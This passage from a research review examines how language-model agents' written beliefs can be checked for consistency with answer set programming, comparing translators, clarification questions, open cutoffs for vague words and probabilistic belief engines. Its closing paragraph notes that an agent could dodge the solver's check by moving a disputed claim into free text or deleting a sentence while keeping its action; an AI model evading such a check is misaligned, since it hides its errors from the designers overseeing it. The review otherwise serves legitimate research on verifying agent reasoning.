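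*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise such cases. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, such as a card with five hearts of which three are red, and derived ten questions from each. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labelled sentences as "true", "false" or "neither". The models were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups whose members were all alike. But on mixed groups, they gave the label "neither" to both "the hearts were red" and "the hearts weren't red" in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15%. The models labelled the negative sentence "false" 84% of the time.

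Better instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers explained the rule in the prompt, Yi-1.5-9B recognised 56% of the cases, up from 1%. But Llama 3.1 8B, which Kostka and Chudziak also used, called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average recognition rate to 1%. The models tended to restate "the dogs barked" as "all the dogs barked" and correctly judge that version false.

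In the city, this mistake could waste an agent's attempts to correct itself. Suppose it writes "the districts have food", and the translator records that all three have food. Clingo finds a conflict with an observation that d4 is empty. The agent treats its sentence as false and writes "the districts don't have food". The translator records that none of them has food, which conflicts with an observation of food in d2. The agent has now used two of its three attempts and still hasn't written the correct sentence, "not all the districts have food".

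This is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it happens. The models in the experiment were small, and larger ones may do better. An agent that names each district separately avoids the problem.

### Language or translator?

Kostka and Chudziak mention vagueness in only one sentence of their analysis. They write that "the vagueness of natural language inputs" limited the belief check, and add that more refined models were better at generating consistent beliefs. They give no examples of vague beliefs, no count of them and no comparison with precise ones. They don't define vagueness, so the word could cover ambiguity, missing information and perhaps ordinary translation errors.

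The second half of the remark suggests that English was only part of the problem. All the models wrote in English, which allows exact terms like "15 units" as well as vague ones like "low". Stronger models may have used more exact wording, or they may have contradicted themselves less. If the same model did the translating, stronger models may also have made fewer translation errors.

When an agent has an exact figure from the simulation and writes "low" anyway, it is being vague out of habit. But when it has to guess the stock of a district it can't observe, "probably low" may be the most accurate thing it can write, and requiring an exact number would make it invent one.

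*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) distinguishes problems caused by the translator from problems in the sentence itself. Translators misuse the formal language, read too much into a sentence or omit parts of it. But some sentences have no single formal equivalent, however good the translator is. Brunello and colleagues likewise regard natural language as inherently ambiguous and therefore a poor input for solvers.

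A better translator could often resolve an ambiguity from context, as a human reader would, but it couldn't recover an amount that the agent never decided on. A vague word may have no correct cutoff for the translator to find, but using the same cutoff every time would prevent some false alarms.

Making the text precise doesn't guarantee a correct program, as an example in *ClarifySTL* shows. After two rounds of questions to the user, the requirement is that signal x₂ will decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula instead requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to decrease by 0.5, and it starts the 30 seconds at time zero. Fang and colleagues present this as a successful translation. The user had already removed the vagueness and ambiguity, so the translator introduced these errors.

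An experiment could measure translation errors and unclear wording separately. Several people who know ASP would translate the same belief texts by hand, using the same background rules as the model. If their programs all give the same verdict and the model's program gives a different one, the model probably mistranslated the text. If their programs give different verdicts, the wording is the more likely cause. The two annotators disagreed on 19% of the contract examples, which suggests that the second case might not be rare, although contracts are harder to read than notes about food deliveries.

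## Can beliefs be stated precisely enough to check?

Simple beliefs can be stated precisely enough to check. "I am in d2" becomes `at(food,d2,0)` with hardly any interpretation. Beliefs about stocks and plans are harder to state precisely. A designer can restrict what the translator may write, have it generate questions about what a sentence means, compare several translations, or use a logic that doesn't force a vague word to have one exact meaning. A more drastic option is to replace the sentences with probabilities. Experiments on these remedies have mostly used puzzles, software and machine requirements. Nobody appears to have tested any of them inside a belief check like Kostka and Chudziak's.

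### Fixed predicates and output grammars

LLMASP restricts the language model to extracting kinds of facts chosen in advance. Alviano, Grillo and colleagues illustrate this in *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation* with a shopper who writes "I want three apples. Also add milk." The system prompts the model separately for each kind of fact, first the products and then the quantities. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model replies "NONE", which the system discards. The model finds two products and one quantity, and an ASP rule then sets the missing quantity of milk to 1.

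That rule shows one way to handle underspecified wording. The translator doesn't guess, and the designer writes the assumption into the program, where anyone can inspect it. The assumption can still be wrong. For example, a rule that agents deliver their whole load unless they state an amount would cause the same false alarm as a translator that silently assumed this.

Alviano and colleagues tested the method on problems from ASP programming contests. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that were correct with the share of correct facts that the model extracted. The table shows average scores in percent.

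| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| no information about the facts | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| a description of the problem | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| the format of the facts | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| description and format | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| LLMASP's separate requests, best version | 80.9 | 98.1 |

Most of the gain came from the format, which suggests that a designer should decide on the predicates before anything else. But the test texts were easier than an agent's written beliefs would be. They came from putting known facts into sentence templates, so every sentence had a matching fact.

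The researchers also tested how much the translator should infer. In a puzzle about robots on a board, the model had to record a wall between two squares as belonging to one of them, and it often chose the wrong one. When the model instead copied both squares and the direction, and ASP rules derived the rest, the smaller model's score rose from 56% to 95% with one of the prompts. In the city, a translator could likewise copy "had 30" and "gave 20 to d2" and leave the subtraction to a rule, which would avoid the earlier mistake of recording two loads at the same time.

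An output grammar restricts the translator further by letting the model produce only text of a certain form. In *LLMASP*, Grillo compared two such forms on a small Llama model: JSON, a verbose data format, and plain tables. With problem descriptions in the prompt, accuracy over 16 problems averaged about 79% for JSON and 75% for tables. The JSON tests took 665 seconds and the table tests took 540. Grillo notes that making a separate model call for each kind of fact makes the whole process slow.

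A grammar guarantees the form of a fact but not its truth. Grillo's example allows three people and three actions, and the output must contain one of each. If the text were about Anna swimming, the model would have to produce something like "Marco sleeps". A grammar for belief texts therefore needs the options "unknown" and "none of these".

Even with those options, the check misses anything that doesn't fit the schema. Suppose the food agent writes, "The medical agent keeps announcing trips to d4 that it never makes", but also plans on the medical agent going to d4 next turn. A reader would see the tension, but a schema with only locations, loads, stocks and planned moves can't represent the first sentence, so clingo never receives it and the text passes the check.

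### Asking what the writer meant

ClarifySTL uses trained detectors to find imprecise wording in machine requirements, and it also prompts the user to fix it. If a number is missing, it prompts the user for one. Ambiguity takes more work because the model first has to identify the possible meanings. GPT-4o translates the requirement into formulas several times, translates the formulas back into English, and compares the results. If they differ, ClarifySTL prompts the user to clarify the difference.

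When GPT-4o used the method in Fang and colleagues' evaluation, people judged 94.6% of its questions about ambiguity to be on target. The share fell to 67.1% when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly and to 45.6% when it received only instructions and examples. Using the method on 50 clear requirements, GPT-4o asked no questions, though two of its outputs were unusable.

After clarification, 91.5% to 98.4% of the final formulas were correct, depending on the dataset and problem type. When general models did the whole job without the trained detectors, 58.3% to 82.4% were correct.

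But asking questions doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues also scored how closely each formula matched a reference. All five general models scored higher on one dataset when they asked questions first, but lower on the other. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, rose from 40.1% to 45.7% on the first and fell from 55.4% to 54.7% on the second. The paper's general conclusion that interactive methods do better holds only for the first dataset.

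The full system needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. Each requirement was a single sentence, and the people who answered had at least three years of experience with the target logic. In a belief check, the agent would have to answer whenever a belief text contains an imprecise word.

An agent can easily answer some of these questions, such as how much food it intends to take to d4. But if it wrote "low" without any cutoff in mind, it will make one up when asked, and may make up a different one on the next turn, so the system should store the answer and reuse it. The system should also accept "I don't know", because the question may be about a district the agent has never seen.

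### Comparing several translations

A system can also have the model translate a sentence several times and compare the formulas. If they are all equivalent, the sentence is probably clear, although the translations may share a mistake. If they differ, choosing the most common one can give the wrong formula.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's cloud service, where a rule requires logging for all methods in part of an interface. Ten translations of the rule fell into four groups. The largest group, with four translations, accepted an interface with no methods, while the next largest, with three, required at least one method. The service treats the absence of any logging as a violation, so the group of three was right, even though it was smaller.

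The method uses a solver to arrange the possible translations of a sentence into formulas by strength in an entailment graph. For example, "the stock is below 10" is stronger than "the stock is below 20" because the first entails the second but not the other way round. A language model then judges whether the sentence covers the gap between neighbouring formulas in the graph. This brackets the sentence between the weakest formulas that guarantee it and the strongest formulas that it guarantees.

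Suppose the candidates for "food in d3 is low" are stocks below 10, below 20 and below 25. The model might judge that a stock below 10 is certainly low and that a low stock is certainly below 25, but that the sentence leaves open whether a stock from 10 to 24 is low. The method then returns this gap as a formula, which Acar and Goldweber call the ambiguity residue. If no case satisfies the formula, the candidates determine the sentence's meaning.

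A belief check could run the solver on both ends of the bracket:

| The agent's other belief | "Low" as below 10 | "Low" as below 25 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 has 5 units | consistent | consistent | no contradiction |
| d3 has 15 units | conflict | consistent | depends on the meaning of "low" |
| d3 has 30 units | conflict | conflict | contradiction |

The sentence conflicts with the other beliefs if the weaker version does, and is consistent with them if the stronger version is. This application follows from the logic, but Acar and Goldweber did not test it. It needs ordinary logic, which their solver uses. When an ASP program contains defaults, a stronger statement can cancel a default and so remove a conflict, and then checking the two versions no longer settles whether the sentence itself conflicts.

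The main test used 64 rules about cloud resources. In 44 cases, all the translations were equivalent. In the other 20, the method always chose a formula strict enough to enforce the rule. Choosing from the largest group gave a formula that was too weak in five cases, and asking a model for the most typical translation did so in two. The researchers also asked the same model to judge each formula as a whole, without the graph. It accepted formulas that were too weak in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. Models apparently judge a small difference between two formulas better than they judge a whole formula.

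A larger test with 152 statements found three choices that were too weak. There may be more, because people inspected only the cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged as suspicious. The same model also wrote the translations and judged the gaps, so it could have repeated the same misreading throughout.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try to make such shared mistakes less likely. They sample ten formulas for a task and cut them into fragments. A program then uses the fragments to build two small formal languages that can express the same formulas, but only with differently shaped expressions. The model writes the specification separately in each language, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

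The test used programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. When the two wrong specifications were in the paired languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. Between 44% and 69% of the accepted specifications passed every test, depending on the model and collection. This pass rate beat the best alternative in five of six comparisons. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as a majority vote.

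It also accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while majority voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Many of the refusals were justified, because the initial samples included a correct formula for only 39% and 13% of the tasks. These specifications are much harder to write than facts about an agent's location, so a translator of belief texts should be able to accept far more.

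One disagreement between the paired languages came from a gap in the task description. The task was to determine whether one word contains another or any rotation of it, and the description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "false" for that case. In the other, all ten required "true". The specifications mostly agreed within each language, so the ambiguity was apparent only when the two were compared. A translator might similarly read "the medical agent left d2 with 20 units" the same way ten times in a row, then differently when the vocabulary changes.

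When two translations remain, the simplest question is about a case where they differ. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes a system, Monty, that asks such questions about claims on Java code. A language model produces up to five formulas. Monty runs each one against the code, has a model compare its meaning with the original claim, and discards poor matches. It keeps the best formula that is true of the code and the best one that is false. If both exist, it finds a concrete case where they differ and asks the user about it. The agent in the city could be asked, "If d3 had 15 units of food, would that be low?", which is easier to answer than a request for a definition.

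On 416 claims, the first formula from the small model Qwen2.5-Coder was right 75% of the time, while 91.6% of the formulas that Monty returned were right. Newer models gained less, with Claude Opus 4.8 going from 90.6% to 92.6% on a subset of the claims. For each of the two models tested on all 416 claims, only nine claims reached the question stage, so most of the improvement must have come from the filtering. A program given the right formula stood in for the user.

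Results were less encouraging for incorrect or misleading claims, the case most relevant to belief checking. The researchers also wrote 66 of these, which a faithful translator should translate as written. Qwen2.5-Coder's first formula was right for 16.7% of them, and Monty reduced that to 7.6%. GPT-oss, a larger model, did better, and Monty raised its score slightly, from 54.5% to 57.6%. The researchers see a bias towards formulas that look valid, which in a belief check would hide the agent's mistakes from the solver.

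### Leaving the cutoff open

All of these methods try to settle on a meaning before the solver runs. For a vague word, the solver can instead search for a meaning that makes the agent's statements fit together. Suppose the agent writes that d2 has 12 units of food, which is low, and that d3 has 15, which isn't:

```
% from the belief text
stock(d2,12).  called_low(d2).
stock(d3,15).  called_not_low(d3).

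% one cutoff for the whole text
{ cutoff(1..40) } = 1.
:- called_low(D),     stock(D,N), cutoff(T), N >= T.
:- called_not_low(D), stock(D,N), cutoff(T), N < T.
```

The choice rule makes clingo pick exactly one cutoff T, and "low" means a stock below T. T must be at least 13 for 12 to be low, and at most 15 for 15 not to be low. The program therefore has three answer sets, with cutoffs of 13, 14 and 15, and the text passes. If the translator had fixed the cutoff at 20, the check would have wrongly found the text inconsistent.

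If the stock of d3 is 9 instead, the first statement still requires a cutoff of at least 13, but the second requires one of at most 9. No cutoff fits both, so there is no answer set. Clingo thus finds a contradiction between vague statements without anyone having to decide what "low" means.

This is close to supervaluationism, the view that a vague word has many acceptable boundaries. The philosopher Kit Fine set out its classic form in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), stressing that borderline sentences can still be logically connected. For example, even if neither 12 nor 9 is clearly low, "12 is low and 9 is not" is false on every acceptable boundary.

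The check can then distinguish statements that conflict under every reading from those that conflict only under some. If the designer considers cutoffs from 10 to 30 acceptable, four short texts come out as follows:

| Statements | Cutoffs that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is low, 35 is not low | all from 10 to 30 | consistent under every reading |
| 12 is low, 15 is not low | 13, 14, 15 | conflict under some readings |
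| 12 is low, 9 is not low | none | conflict under every reading |
| 4 is not low | none | conflict under every reading |

The agent should rewrite its beliefs only in the last two cases. In the second case, its statements have just narrowed down what it means by "low". In all three answer sets, a stock of 12 or less is low and a stock of 15 or more isn't, while 13 and 14 could be either.

The last row depends on the range of cutoffs the designer allows. If the designer allowed any cutoff from 1 upwards, "4 is not low" would pass on its own, because the cutoff could be 4. A wide range prevents false alarms but lets some absurd statements pass.

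The same technique works for "about as much as". In the earlier example, d2, d3 and d4 had stocks of 30, 24 and 18 units, and the agent called each neighbouring pair about equal but said that d2 clearly had more than d4. If "about as much" means a difference of at most K, and "clearly more" means a difference above K, then K can be any whole number from 6 to 11. Clingo could also choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence. If only one reading fits, the system could ask the agent to confirm it rather than assume it.

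The method assumes that the agent always uses "low" in the same way. But an agent might reasonably call 15 units low in a district two moves away and not in an adjacent one. Separate cutoffs for near and far districts would allow this, but each added cutoff makes contradictions harder to find, and if every sentence had its own, the check would find none. The translator also has to recognise that "running short" and "low" mean the same thing. No published experiment seems to have tried open cutoffs on belief texts, so it isn't clear how many false alarms they would prevent.

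### Prices, probabilities and tolerated contradictions

An ordinary constraint eliminates every answer set that breaks it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Alviano and colleagues use both to find the largest group of guests at an event who all know each other. The ordinary constraint rules out any group containing two guests who don't know each other. The weak one adds a one-point penalty for every guest left out, so clingo searches for the answer set with the lowest total penalty.

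A belief check could charge for every belief that the solver drops:

```
{ hold(B) } :- belief(B).
:~ belief(B), weight(B,W), not hold(B). [W,B]
```

Suppose the food agent's location came from the simulation and has a weight of 10, while its planned move has a weight of 2. If the two conflict, the solver drops the plan because it has the lower weight. This gives the agent a suggested repair, which an unsatisfiable core doesn't. But the result depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose. If the solver may drop any belief, the program also always has an answer set as long as the background rules are consistent, so the designer needs to limit the total weight of dropped beliefs, above which the text fails.

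Probabilistic versions of ASP are better suited to hedges. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* introduced P-log, a language that gives each answer set a probability. The agent that knew exactly one of three districts had run out of food has three answer sets, and without further information each gets a probability of 1/3. District d2 has food in two of them, so "d2 has food" has a probability of 2/3, as do "d3 has food" and "d4 has food". If "probably" means more than half, then "d2 probably has food" is true, and so are the same sentences about d3 and d4, although the three districts can't all have food.

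A paraconsistent logic keeps a contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions. If an agent contradicts itself about its location, conclusions can still be drawn from what the agent wrote about the stock in d4. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, and in ASP a single conflict leaves the whole program without an answer set.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine such a logic with a language model. In separate prompts, they ask the model whether it can verify each simple statement and whether it can refute it. The model's knowledge is contradictory if it can do both and incomplete if it can do neither. In their example, the model could neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

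The system checked 228 statements about the safety of medicines and another 712 inferred from them, and found 92 contradictions. Some involved inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The collection as a whole remained usable. On two sets of factual questions, asking for both verification and refutation raised a measure of accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but the system also declined to answer more often.

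This kind of logic doesn't require every statement to be true or false, which Allen and colleagues consider an advantage for vague words. A stock can be neither low nor not low, as many people say of borderline cases. But the logic doesn't show whether an agent that writes "low and not low" is describing a borderline stock or has made a mistake. The logic would be most useful after the third failed attempt in Kostka and Chudziak's system, when the agent has to act on beliefs that still conflict. The agent could then ignore the contradictory statements and rely on the others.

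### Probabilities instead of sentences

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) replaces the language model's written beliefs with a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each, which a separate program maintains. When the model chooses an action, it sees only these probabilities, not the history.

After each action a and observation o, the program computes the new probability of each state s′. It first predicts where the action leads by adding up b(s) × T(s′ | s, a) over all states s, where b(s) is the old probability of s and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. It then multiplies the sum by Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o in s′ after action a, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

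Suppose again that one of the three districts d2, d3 and d4 is empty, with a probability of 1/3 each, and that the stocks don't change. A colleague whose reports are right 90% of the time reports that d4 has food. The chance of this report is 0.9 if d2 or d3 is empty and 0.1 if d4 is. Multiplying these chances by 1/3 gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.03, and after rescaling, the probabilities that d2, d3 or d4 is empty are about 47%, 47% and 5%. A language model might have written only "d4 has food", which leaves out the 5% chance that d4 is empty.

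Probabilities computed this way can't contradict each other, so they need no consistency check. The nearest thing to a contradiction is an observation with zero probability in every remaining state. The rescaling step then divides by zero, so the designer knows that something in the model of the world is wrong.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on a simulated attack on a computer network and on the Tiger problem, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. They compared it with six other methods. They included one of these, an agent that tracked its beliefs in natural language, to find out whether any explicit belief helps or only a probabilistic one does. They report that the engine improved rewards, the accuracy of the stated probabilities and the consistency of decisions on both tasks.

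They also prove that a language model paired with the engine decides from the belief state alone, and that the best possible strategy can have this form. The model may not find that strategy, however. Models in the Hanabi experiment often chose the wrong move even with a correct description of everyone's beliefs.

The engine needs a complete model of the world in advance, with every state and the values of T and Z. The Tiger problem has only two states, but the city has nine stocks (three resources in each of three districts), and with ten possible levels each, they make a billion combinations. The program could track each stock separately with only nine short lists, but it would then lose connections between the stocks, such as the fact that exactly one district is empty.

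### Content that no schema foresaw

Every restricted format requires someone to decide in advance what an agent might need to believe. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue in *Position* that natural language has an advantage when nobody can do this. People constantly encounter things that no fixed vocabulary covers, and ordinary language lets them mention what matters and leave out the rest.

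A speaker may leave out a detail because they expect the listener to work out what they prefer, or because they have no preference. For example, if the food agent writes "I will take some food to d4", it may have 20 units in mind, or any amount may do. If any amount will do, requiring a number adds a commitment that the agent never made and that could later cause a conflict.

Wagner and colleagues also derive when a formal description needs fewer bits than one in natural language. If a description has to convey σ bits of information about the intended result, natural language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general language for a special subject. A formal description always specifies the whole result, so it needs H + R bits, where H is the information in the full result and R is the formal language's own redundancy. Natural language therefore needs more bits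 once σ exceeds H + R − Δ. Their argument is about people describing images, programs or sounds that they want a machine to produce, but similar reasoning applies to belief texts. For example, a stock of exactly 15 units belongs in a fixed field, while a suspicion that the medical agent's announcements are unreliable is easier to express in a sentence.

They recommend hybrid systems, and a belief text could be a hybrid too. It might have fields for locations, loads, stocks and planned moves, each of which could be "unknown", followed by free text for everything else. Clingo would check the fields, perhaps with open cutoffs for words like "low", and a language model would look for conflicts between the free text and the fields. The agent could still avoid clingo's check by moving a disputed claim from a field into the free text, just as it can now delete a sentence and keep the action. Requiring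 a field for every move the agent submits could prevent some of this.
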